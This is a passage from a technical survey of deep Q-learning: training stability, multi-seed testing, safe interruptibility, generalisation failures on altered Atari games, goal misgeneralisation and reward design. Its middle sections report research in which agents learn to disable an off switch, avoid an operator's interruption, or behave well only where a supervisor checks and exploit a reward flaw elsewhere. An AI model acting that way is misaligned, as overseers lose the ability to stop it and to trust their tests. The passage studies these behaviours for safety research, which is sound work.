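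Their practical method, PQN, plays many copies of a game in parallel and trains on the new experience from all of them. The parallel games supply the variety that the deep Q-network gets from its replay memory, and the data come from the current policy instead of a mixture of old ones. PQN's targets combine several actual rewards with later estimates, as in TD(lambda). On a set of ten Atari games, PQN did much better with a lambda of 0.65 than with 0, and removing the normalisation lowered performance significantly. Adding a replay memory of a million transitions gave the same final performance but took about six times as long.

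PQN reached human-level scores in 40 of 57 Atari games. With an extra 100 million frames, it matched Rainbow's median score after a few hours of training per game, while Rainbow took about three days. It did worst in games that are hard to explore. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) redesigns the layers of PQN that process the image and, like PQN, uses neither replay nor a target network.

Another approach changes how the network represents a value. *Stop Regressing* (2024) trains value functions by classification and tests this on Atari games, chess and robotic manipulation. In such methods, the network assigns probabilities to a set of value ranges, and its estimate is the average of these ranges, weighted by probability. If the ranges together cover −100 to 100, no estimate can fall outside that interval. This rules out soft divergence on Atari, but an estimate inside the interval can still be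 wrong.

There is good reason to think these methods prevent runaway estimates, but the case that they solve other kinds of instability is weaker. A theorem about where the weights converge does not limit how often the greedy action changes before they do. The Atari results for PQN come from three seeds per game, too few to measure how much its agents differ from one another. Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation increased the loss of plasticity in their experiments.

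### Testing one checkpoint or one seed

Suppose a developer saves a copy of a Double DQN agent during training and approves its greedy action in each of 1,000 states from the replay memory. Going by Schaul and colleagues' average, about 90 of those actions will be different after one more update. Most of the changes probably make little difference to the score. But two actions can earn the same reward and differ in something the reward leaves out, such as whether a robot scratches the floor. An update that switches between them can turn a pass on a safety test into a failure without changing the score, so a steady score is not evidence that the test would keep giving the same result.

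The developer can avoid this by testing the exact network they will deploy and not updating it afterwards. If training has to continue, testing several checkpoints would give some idea of how much the results vary, but an agent like the simulated ant could pass every test and collapse later.

A test on one seed covers only one of the agents that the training procedure could produce. If five agents with different seeds all pass, the failure rate could still be up to 45 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. To bring that limit below 5 per cent, 59 agents would all have to pass. Training that many agents on one game with the deep Q-network of 2015 would have taken about six years of simulated play. Gallici and colleagues can train PQN on all 57 Atari games in about the time that a traditional deep Q-network needs for one, so testing 59 seeds on a single game is now practical, at least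 in a simulator.

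## What the update rule implies for exploration, interruption and override

Trained agents can also differ for a more systematic reason than the random seed. Two agents with the same reward, the same environment and unlimited experience can learn different behaviour because their update rules differ. Q-learning and its on-policy relative Sarsa both move Q(s, a) part of the way towards a target, but the targets differ in one term:

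$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

In Sarsa's target, *a′* is the action that the agent actually takes in *s′*. Sarsa is named after what the update uses: state, action, reward, state, action. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues note in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (2000) that Sarsa and Q-learning are identical if the agent always takes the greedy action. They differ when something else determines some of the actions, such as random exploration or a human operator.

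### Walking beside a cliff

Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten cells between them are a cliff. Every step gives a reward of -1, except that a step onto the cliff gives -100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are not discounted, and epsilon stays at 0.1.

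The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 steps, for a return of −13, while a route one row higher takes 15. Q-learning learns the route along the edge because its target for each cell is calculated as if the agent will take the best action next. But the agent keeps exploring. With four actions and epsilon at 0.1, it steps down by accident 2.5 per cent of the time in each of the ten cells above the cliff, so it falls on about 22 per cent of its walks along the edge.

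Sarsa's targets include these accidents. A 2.5 per cent chance of losing 100 points is an expected loss of 2.5 points in every cell along the edge. The route one row higher loses only 2 extra points in total and rarely leads to a fall, so Sarsa learns to keep away from the edge and collects more reward during training. If epsilon were 0.001, the expected loss from falls would be about a quarter of a point over all ten cells, and the edge would be the better route for Sarsa too.

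If the developers switch exploration off after training, the ranking reverses. The Q-learning agent walks along the edge without falling, while the Sarsa agent still makes a detour around a danger that no longer exists. Someone who assumes optimal behaviour will correctly predict the Q-learning agent's route but not the Sarsa agent's, which also depends on how much that agent explored during training.

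Singh and colleagues give a three-state task in which exploration changes which action is best. Without exploration, the two actions in one state are worth 75.8 and 74.9. If half of all actions are exploratory, they are worth 58.6 and 58.8. Singh and colleagues also prove that Sarsa with a table of values converges to the optimal values if exploration fades to zero slowly enough that the agent still tries every action infinitely often. Epsilon fades slowly enough if it equals c/n, where c is a constant between 0 and 1 and n is the number of visits to the state. Under such a schedule, both Sarsa and Q-learning would end up on the edge of the cliff.

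### Interruption as a forced action

An operator who stops an agent also changes the experience it learns from. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. Leaving aside the time spent going out, a trip that succeeds half the time earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort boxes. The operator wanted to keep the robot dry without changing its task. In other settings, an agent might learn to disable the button that stops it.

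Orseau and Armstrong propose that an interruption should replace the agent's policy for a while and leave the rest of the world alone. Let π be the agent's own policy and π^INT the policy that the operator imposes, such as "step back from the ledge". The agent then chooses its actions with these probabilities:

$$\theta\, I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta\, I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

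I(s) is 1 in states that call for an interruption, for example because the operator has pressed the button, and 0 in other states, though values in between are also possible. θ is the probability that the button works. An agent is safely interruptible if θ can rise to 1 over time while π approaches the policy that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted the agent again.

The button has to fail sometimes because if the operator always stops the agent in some state, the agent can never try its other actions there. One schedule that works sets epsilon to c/√n and θ to 1 − c′/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state and c and c′ are constants of at most 1. With c′ at 0.1, the button fails one time in ten on the first visit and one time in a hundred on the hundredth, which could be unacceptable for a robot on a ledge.

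### Why Q-learning's limit stays the same

Q-learning converges to the same table no matter which policy produced the experience, as long as the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. An operator who forces some of the actions only changes that policy. Orseau and Armstrong use this to prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not.

Their counterexample for Sarsa has two states and a gamma of 0.5. In s1, action *a* earns 1 and leads to s2, while *b* earns 0.9 and stays in s1. In s2, *a* earns 1 and stays there, while *b* earns nothing and leads back to s1. The operator interrupts the agent in s2 by forcing it to take *b*. As θ approaches 1 and exploration fades, the estimates in s1 approach these limits:

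| Action in s1 | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, towards the interruption | 2 | 1.45 |
| *b*, away from it | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The Q-learning agent keeps going to s2, where the operator stops it every time. Its rewards alternate between 1 and 0, for a return of about 1.33, although its estimate is 2. Anyone who reads its estimates can predict its choice correctly but will expect too much reward. Sarsa's estimate for *b* is accurate, and the Sarsa agent earns more because it avoids the interruption.

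Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by changing the action used in its target. Their Safe Sarsa draws *a′* from the agent's own policy, even if the operator then forces a different action. If exploration fades over time, its estimates converge to those of Q-learning.

These results hold only in the limit, and only under strong assumptions. The environment must have finitely many states, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. Values must be stored in a table, learning rates must shrink as in the convergence theorem, and exploration must never end. The interruption must change only the agent's actions. If somebody carries the robot indoors while it is fetching a box, Q-learning treats fetching a box as having led indoors, and learns from that as from any other outcome.

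A safely interruptible agent is merely indifferent to the button. If the shortest route to a reward ran over the button and broke it, a Q-learning agent would take that route. It would also not prepare for an interruption it could foresee. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that is stopped at two o'clock every night and should leave its work in good order beforehand. They think predictable interruptions like this may need a completely different solution.

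### Tests in small grid worlds

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested such predictions in *AI Safety Gridworlds* on two deep learning agents, Rainbow (the extended deep Q-network) and A2C. A2C is an on-policy actor-critic method, which trains a policy directly and uses value estimates to guide it. Both agents used small networks with two hidden layers of 100 units and trained for a million steps on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. They earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step.

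In the off-switch task, the direct route to the goal passes through a cell where the agent has a 50 per cent chance of getting stuck for the rest of the 100-step episode. A button off this route disables the interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same task, gives the rewards as 42 for the direct route without an interruption and 38 for the detour to the button. An interrupted episode earns −100, so the direct route is worth −29 on average, and an agent that maximises reward should press the button.

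A2C learned to press the button, and Rainbow did not. A2C learns from the returns of its own episodes, interruptions included, while Rainbow computes its targets as if the agent will be free to take the best action next. Rainbow ignored the button only because Leike and colleagues changed their code to record the action that was carried out, not the one the agent proposed. During an interruption, the agent proposed "left" and the environment carried out "up", which left the agent where it was. If the program had stored "left", moving left from that cell would have appeared to fail often, and the estimates would have favoured the button. Whether a deep Q-network is indifferent to an off switch can depend on which action the programmer stores in the replay memory.

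The same indifference does harm in the whisky task. A flask of whisky on the direct route to the goal earns 5 points, but drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so the agent then moves mostly at random. Rainbow drank the whisky because its targets are calculated as if it would walk straight to the goal afterwards. When Leike and colleagues replaced its Q-learning update with Sarsa's, it learned to walk around the flask. They left A2C out of this test because it does not use epsilon-greedy exploration.

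Rainbow normally uses targets with several actual rewards, which depend on the actions the agent took. Leike and colleagues reduced this to one reward because, with three, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

Another task tested safety during learning. The agent had to cross an island without stepping into the water, and it received its distance from the water as an extra input. Both agents learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Random exploration does not avoid danger, and neither method used the distance to limit which actions the agent tried.

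Leike and colleagues trained 20 seeds in each task and discarded the worst quarter, mainly because A2C was unstable. The results therefore show what these agents learned when training went well, but are weaker evidence of how often training goes well.

### Which action enters the target

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning to Sarsa being on-policy and Q-learning off-policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this distinction does not predict the behaviour. They consider any rule that takes the agent's policy and returns an action, which may differ from the one the agent chose. Examples include safety constraints, broken motors and supervisors who inspect the whole policy before allowing a step.

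Langlois and Everitt distinguish two on-policy versions of Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa, like Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in its target from the agent's own policy. It converges to the same values as Q-learning, which are those of a world without any modification. Empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent carried out, so its estimates take account of modifications in later steps. It can converge only if a consistent solution exists, and Langlois and Everitt give an example in which none does. They also consider evolution strategies, which vary the policy and keep the changes that raise total reward. These strategies take account of every modification that affects the reward.

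To compare the methods, they designed a task in which the agent chooses between working in a simulation and working in reality. It can complete the work honestly for 0 points in simulation or 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward for 1 or 3. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor first simulates what its policy would do in the simulation. If the answer is to exploit the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task, at a cost of 3 points. The agent's first choice is reversed 10 per cent of the time, so that it sees both settings. All 100 training runs of each method gave the same policy:

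| Method | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploit | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

(The averages follow from the rewards and the 10 per cent reversals, without discounting.)

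An agent that chose reality and always completed the work honestly would average 1.8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa do far worse because the supervisor stops them nearly every time and they never adapt. Empirical Sarsa learns that entering reality leads to an abort, so it avoids the supervisor by choosing the simulation. The policy from evolution strategies behaves well in the one place where the supervisor looks and exploits the flaw elsewhere.

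Langlois and Everitt say that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably the best agents here despite their low reward, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious. A supervisor who used simulated behaviour to predict real behaviour would be right about these two agents but wrong about the one with the highest reward.

They also ran all four methods on simplified versions of the off-switch and whisky tasks. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. No method got both right, because each either allowed for changes to its actions in both tasks or ignored them in both. A designer can get both right with Q-learning by choosing which action the program stores in each case. If it stores the action that the drunken agent intended, Q-learning treats the stumbling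 as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. For interruptions, it should store the action that the operator forced.

### Environments that respond to the policy

In the simulation task, the outcome of an action in reality depends on what the agent would have done elsewhere, which the Bellman equation assumes never happens. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what methods based on action values learn when rewards or next states depend directly on the agent's policy. Its practical example is a self-driving car. Caution looks best when the car tries it on random days, but once other drivers know that the car always drives cautiously, they cut in front of it more often.

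The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take a transparent box as well. A predictor who knows the agent's policy has filled the opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave the transparent one. In Bell and colleagues' version, the opaque box contains 10 with probability p, where p is the agent's own probability of taking that box alone, and the transparent box contains 5. Taking one box is worth 10p and taking both is worth 10p + 5. The policy as a whole earns

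$$p \times 10p + (1-p)(10p+5) = 5 + 5p$$

The best policy is therefore to take one box every time, for a reward of 10. But at any given p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, and this is the difference an agent sees when it compares action values. If an agent that keeps exploring while becoming greedier settles at all, it will settle on taking both boxes and earn 5.

Bell and colleagues prove this in general. If such an agent's policy converges and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the agent takes has the highest expected reward given that it follows that policy. The theorem also applies to a network whose estimates become accurate, because it does not require a table. An optimal policy need not be ratifiable, as Newcomb's problem shows.

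Some agents never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities and earns 10 if it avoids Death, who knows the agent's policy and goes to the city it is more likely to choose. Tossing a coin earns 5 on average and is the only ratifiable policy. An epsilon-greedy agent with little exploration cannot follow that policy, because it nearly always goes to the city with the higher estimated value. It earns almost nothing there, so the estimate falls until the agent prefers the other city. Boltzmann exploration can produce a mixed policy, and in a similar problem Bell and colleagues found that agents using it reliably converged to the best mixed policy if the randomness faded slowly. They also constructed a problem with three actions in which such an agent almost surely does not converge.

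Even the long-run frequency of each action may not settle. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent copies the agent's probabilities and the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, epsilon-greedy agents played one action for a long time, then switched to another, and the periods between switches grew longer. Bell and colleagues suspect but have not proved that this pattern continues forever. If it does, a longer record of past behaviour would not give a more stable estimate of how often the agent plays rock.

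Leike and colleagues had seen the same difficulty in a deep network. In one of their tasks, an adversary puts the reward in whichever of two boxes the agent has chosen less often. Rainbow learned to push against a wall until a random exploratory action moved it left or right. This worked reasonably well until the exploration rate fell towards 0.01 and its behaviour became almost deterministic. A2C, which can learn a random policy, did nearly as well as possible.

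*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* cites Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to evaluate whole policies more directly.

 Published in 2026, that paper applies an agent of this kind to problems with a single state.

### Evidence from deep networks

Of these researchers, only Leike and colleagues tested the predictions about interruption on deep networks, and their networks were small. Langlois and Everitt's convergence proofs cover tabular learners, and Bell and colleagues' experiments used one-state problems. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* used the grid worlds again in 2026, but with language-model agents, so they do not show whether a larger deep Q-network would stay indifferent to interruption.

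The result for tables may not carry over unchanged to networks, because interruptions alter how often the agent visits each state. In a table, this affects only the speed of learning, provided that the agent still tries every action in every state. In a network, the states share weights, so the mixture of states in the replay memory also affects the estimates the network learns. If an operator always stops a robot near a ledge, the memory will hold few examples from beyond that point, and the network's estimates there will depend mostly on what it learned elsewhere. The forced actions could therefore change the greedy action, even though they never enter the Q-learning target. One could test this directly by training the same deep Q-network many times with and without interruptions, and checking whether its greedy actions differ more between the two conditions than between random seeds.

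## How trained agents behave when the game changes

In repeated tests since 2018, mostly on Atari games, agents that played a game well often failed after small changes that hardly trouble a person. An agent's past behaviour can therefore be a poor guide even to how it will play a slightly altered game, where prediction looks safest.

### Why a high score leaves the policy open

Training corrects a network's estimates for the states the agent visits. Many networks can give the same estimates for those states but different ones everywhere else, and the training score does not show which of these networks the agent has learned.

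For example, in Atari Pong the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down after the ball, with a small delay. The picture therefore contains two clues to the height of the ball, the ball itself and the opponent's paddle. Suppose an agent steers its own paddle towards the height

$$\alpha\, b + (1-\alpha)\, e$$

where b is the height of the ball, e is the height of the opponent's paddle and α is a number between 0 and 1. As long as b and e are nearly equal, every α produces nearly the same moves and the same score. If the opponent's paddle stops at 50 while the ball flies to 90, an agent with α at 1 moves to 90 and returns the ball. With α at 0.5 it moves to 70, and with α at 0 it stays at 50.

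More practice against the same opponent does not help identify α, because it only adds states in which the two clues agree. The value of α instead depends on factors such as the initial weights or which clue the network can extract more easily.

### Amidar from unfamiliar positions

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty, Lee and colleagues tested an improved deep Q-network in two kinds of unfamiliar state in the game Amidar. The player earns points by walking along the line segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies. The first kind of state was reachable in the normal game, but the agent's own policy did not lead there. To produce these states, the researchers let the agent take over from a human player or a different agent, or made it take 10 or 20 random actions. The second kind could never occur in the normal game. To produce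 these, they wrote their own version of Amidar, in which they could add a segment, mark segments as already walked, remove or shift enemies, and move the player's starting point.

In one example they marked a single segment as walked before the game began. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell by a factor of about ten. The worst failures came from marking one to four segments and from moving the starting point. The agent then mostly stood still, and many episodes ended before it had completed a single segment. The altered games were not much harder in themselves, since new agents trained on these two versions earned 77 and 90 per cent of the normal reward. (The same check is less reassuring for the version with fewer enemies, where even a specially trained agent earned only 14 per cent.)

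The agent's value estimates did not indicate when it would fail. Their errors were small and centred on zero in the normal game, but in unfamiliar states the network always overestimated, and by more where the agent earned less. In the last hidden layer, however, the activations for the states with the worst failures were far from those for the training states. An observer with access to the network and its training data could use that distance as a warning sign, though the evidence comes from one game.

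The states from human play also test the inference Mnih and colleagues drew from their Space Invaders plot, in which states from human and agent play overlapped. In Amidar, the agent did better in reachable states than in impossible ones, but it still overestimated the value of the reachable states.

Witty and colleagues then tried to train agents that would do better in unfamiliar states. Starting every training episode with 50 random actions helped most, almost doubling the reward both after human play and in the impossible states. Smaller fully connected layers helped somewhat. Training until the score stopped rising made the agent slightly worse in unfamiliar states than stopping earlier.

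### Other modes of the same game

Many Atari cartridges came with several modes designed for human players. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained deep Q-networks on the default mode of four games for 50 million frames, then tested them on other modes without further training. They repeated this with regularisation, which combined a penalty on large weights with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The last column of the table gives the score of a network trained from scratch on the new mode.

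| Game and new mode | Default training | With regularisation | Trained on new mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 456 | 754 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43 | 31 | 68 |
| Hero, start at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 |

In Freeway the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and "go up and avoid the cars" would work in every mode. The network scored about 31 in the default mode but only half as much when some cars changed speed, although everything on the screen looked the same. As the network trained on the default mode, its score there kept improving, but its score in the modes with faster traffic rose at first and later fell.

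Regularisation helped in most modes, but the gains varied a lot between runs. It was more useful when the network was then trained further in the new mode. After another 50 million frames on Freeway's faster traffic, the regularised network scored 25.4, while a network trained for 100 million frames on that mode alone scored 7.5. The first network had evidently learned something reusable about the game, even though its policy had failed in the new mode.

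If the new mode is harder, as it clearly is with faster traffic, a person's score might fall too. A fall in score therefore does not show that the agent had relied on the wrong features.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) identifies the feature that a trained Pong agent relied on. The researchers built agents that receive a list of objects and relations, such as the vertical distance between two paddles, and choose actions with a decision tree that a person can read. The Pong tree based its moves on the distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then found a correlation above 99 per cent between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on an Atari screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable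 clue.

Researchers tested ordinary convolutional agents, trained from pixels with proximal policy optimisation, in a version of Pong where the opponent was invisible but still playing. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play, and the scores of deep Q-networks fell similarly. This test alone is not decisive, because a screen with one paddle is unlike anything in training and might confuse a network for that reason. A second version keeps everything visible and only stops the opponent's paddle while the ball approaches the agent. In later tests of this version, deep Q-networks fell from 19 points to −15, on a scale from −21 to 21.

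When Delfosse and colleagues retrained their agents without the opponent in the list of objects, the agents learned to play both normal Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. The original agents therefore already had the information they needed to play well.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already raised this problem, which the researchers describe as previously unknown. Its agents learned a better policy against an opponent that always followed the ball than against one that followed it only part of the time. The paper suggested that the agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra clue, which made them unsuitable for an exhibit where visitors would play against them.

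### Simpler games and lower scores

If a change makes a game easier and the agent still fails, greater difficulty cannot explain the failure. This is the idea behind *HackAtari* (2024), a set of 50 variations on 16 Atari games that has since grown to more than 224 on 33 games. The software overwrites the console's memory while a game runs, for example to stop all the cars in Freeway.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested six algorithms on 32 variations of 17 games. Four were the deep Q-network and its descendants C51, M-DQN and i-DQN. The other two were proximal policy optimisation and IMPALA, an actor-critic method that collects experience from many copies of the game at once. All the agents trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions, which rule out memorised sequences. The researchers also recruited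 people online, who practised the normal game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one variation for 15. The table gives scores before and after the change.

| Game and change | Deep Q-network | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
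| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Pong, opponent stops | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms Pacman, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 variations that people also played, and the other algorithms generally lost more. People improved on 13 of the 15, did slightly worse on one and did clearly worse on Ms Pacman.

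The title's comparison with human intelligence goes further than this evidence supports. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, and only about eight or nine people played each game. These people all played the variation last, so some of their improvement must come from practice, whereas the agents had stopped learning. Some variations also change how many points are available. The Kangaroo variation removes the monkeys that agents had been punching for points, so a lower score is partly unavoidable. In several games the deep Q-network's score fell only to about a beginner's level, and in Space Invaders it still outscored people.

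These objections do not explain why the deep Q-network scored 0 in Freeway when the cars were parked, which should make crossing the road trivial, or why turning the paddle and ball red ruined its play in Breakout. The agent receives only greyscale images, so the recolouring changed only the brightness of its input.

Some changes did no harm. The deep Q-network scored 144 in Breakout when all the bricks were red, compared with 123 before, and its score in Star Gunner quadrupled when the flying enemies stopped moving. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by a single pixel cut its score by two thirds. A person judging by eye which of these changes was the smallest would have made poor predictions. (Researchers have also found that tiny pixel changes, chosen to mislead the network, can make trained agents fail.)

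IMPALA's performance fell less overall, and barely fell when the Pong opponent stopped. Blüml and colleagues suggest several reasons, including its smoother updates, but IMPALA also used a more complex network, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. Two agents that both win at ordinary Pong can therefore behave very differently after the same change.

Changes in colour did not affect agents that receive a list of objects, as one would expect. The decision-tree agents of Delfosse and colleagues lost only about 20 per cent of their performance overall, but most other object-based agents still failed when objects moved differently.

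### Does looking inside help?

A saliency map marks the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) used such maps in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* to show what strong agents attend to and to judge whether they act for the right reasons. The maps also helped non-experts reason about the agents.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use saliency maps and found that the explanations they drew from them were often subjective and impossible to refute. They proposed turning each explanation into a prediction about the game. If a map suggests that the agent is reacting to a certain object, researchers should move or remove the object and check whether the behaviour changes as expected. After testing three types of map this way on Atari games, they concluded that saliency maps are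 better for suggesting hypotheses than for explaining behaviour.

A map shows that an object matters to the network, but not how the network uses it. The maps for agents trained on Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles, which is consistent with sensible play. However, an agent could choose its paddle's height from the opponent's paddle and use the ball only for timing, and its map would still highlight all three objects. Only the altered games revealed that the agents relied on the opponent.

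Inspection worked better when the researchers had restricted the agent so that they could read its policy, as with the decision tree. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports a similar success in Pong, where training removed most of a network's connections and the small network that remained revealed the same flaw. However, this network received the positions of the paddles and ball as numbers, and a network that starts from pixels is much harder to read.

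Some agents also learn a simulator of the game, called a world model, and train their policy inside it. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) tested the world models of five such agents directly and found them much weaker than the agents' play suggested. This gap was also widespread across a benchmark of 26 Atari games. A strong score is therefore poor evidence that an agent has an accurate model of its game, even when the agent was built to learn one.

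### Running past the coin

The Amidar agent that stood still had lost its competence. In a changed environment, an agent can also keep its skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level.

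The reward was correct throughout, but in training, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned exactly the same amount, so the reward could not favour one over the other. An observer who had watched thousands of successful runs could not have told them apart either. The test does not show that the agent represents the end of the level as a goal. It may only have learned to keep moving right whenever nothing is in the way.

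These agents learned by policy gradient, which adjusts a policy directly, rather than by Q-learning. The same ambiguity would arise for a deep Q-network, because a value function based on the wall would fit the training rewards as well as one based on the coin. But the experiment does not show how often a deep Q-network would learn the wrong one.

An agent's score falls both when it loses competence and when it capably pursues the wrong outcome, so someone has to watch what it does to tell which has happened. The difference matters for safety because an agent that freezes usually does little, while one that remains capable can keep pursuing the wrong outcome despite obstacles.

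### How much variety training needs

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on sets of levels in which the coin was sometimes in a random place. The more often this happened, the less often the agent ignored the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that letting the coin appear anywhere in just the last 20 per cent of a training level was enough for the agent to learn to collect it anywhere in the level. A likely reason is that running straight to the wall now missed some coins during training, and so earned less reward than going to the coin.

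Variety in other features did not have this effect. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, and the agent still learned to go to the end. As a remedy, the paper proposes letting the agent keep learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward there, and reports that this agent did pursue the coin. But in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Packer, Gao and colleagues compared algorithms under controlled conditions and found that the ordinary ones generalised better than those designed to generalise.

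A developer can therefore make past behaviour a better guide to future behaviour by separating, during training, features that would otherwise always occur together, but must first know which features those are. The CoinRun researchers knew because they had made the features occur together themselves, whereas in Pong the pairing was part of the original game. Deep Q-networks had played Pong well since at least 2015, but no one confirmed until 2024 that they depended on the opponent's paddle.

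## What the reward does and does not determine

The CoinRun agent ran past the coin although its reward was correct. In many other cases, including the deep Q-network, the reward that trains an agent differs from the quantity people judge it by. Anyone who assumes such an agent is optimal has to ask which reward it is optimal for.

### Clipped rewards and game scores

Mnih and colleagues tested their agents on the ordinary game score, but in training they counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. This clipping let them use one learning rate for all the games, even though some award single points and others award thousands. They acknowledged that clipping could affect performance, because the agent cannot tell a large reward from a small one.

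Suppose an agent has time to collect either four items worth 1 point each or one item worth 100. With clipping and a gamma of 0.99, four rewards on successive actions are worth 3.94 and the single large one is worth 1. An agent with perfect value estimates takes the four small items and scores 4 points instead of 100. Further training cannot correct this, because the agent's behaviour is already optimal for the clipped rewards.

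The discount factor also makes the agent's objective differ from the game score, which has no discount. Suppose the agent can have one point now or ten points on successive actions starting 300 actions later, which is 20 seconds of play. The ten later points are together worth about 0.47 points when the agent chooses, so the optimal agent takes the one point now. Losing a life also ends a training episode, although the game continues. To predict the agent's behaviour by assuming it is optimal, you would have to solve the task with all three changes.

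In Pong every point already counts as 1, so clipping the reward changes nothing. The published tests that switched off parts of the deep Q-network covered replay, the target network and the convolutional layers but not clipping, so they do not show how much clipping lowered scores in other games.

Even the true score may reward behaviour the designers did not want. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, as quoted in the discussion under Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), notes that in some games an agent can maximise its score by getting stuck in a loop of small rewards. Clipping raises the relative value of such loops, because it shrinks the large rewards the agent gives up by staying in them.

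### Learning the reward from comparisons

For many tasks, nobody can write down a suitable score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained a network, called a reward model, to estimate the reward from people's choices between short clips of the agent's behaviour. In the Atari games, they blanked out the on-screen score because the reward model could otherwise have learned to read it. The Atari agents learned by A2C, the on-policy actor-critic method, not Q-learning.

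Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used a descendant of the deep Q-network and added demonstrations by an expert player. The training had these steps:

1. The expert plays between three and nine episodes of the game.
2. The Q-network learns to imitate the expert, by raising the value of the expert's action above the others by a fixed margin.
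3. The agent plays, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long.
4. The reward model learns to predict the annotator's choices from the pictures in the clips.
5. The agent trains for 100,000 steps on the rewards that the model assigns. The annotator then compares some new clips, and the reward model trains again.

The researchers repeated the last stage 500 times, for a total of 50 million steps and 6,800 comparisons. At their assumed rate of 750 an hour, the comparisons would take about nine hours.

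Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the model's rewards over two clips. The model's probability that the annotator prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

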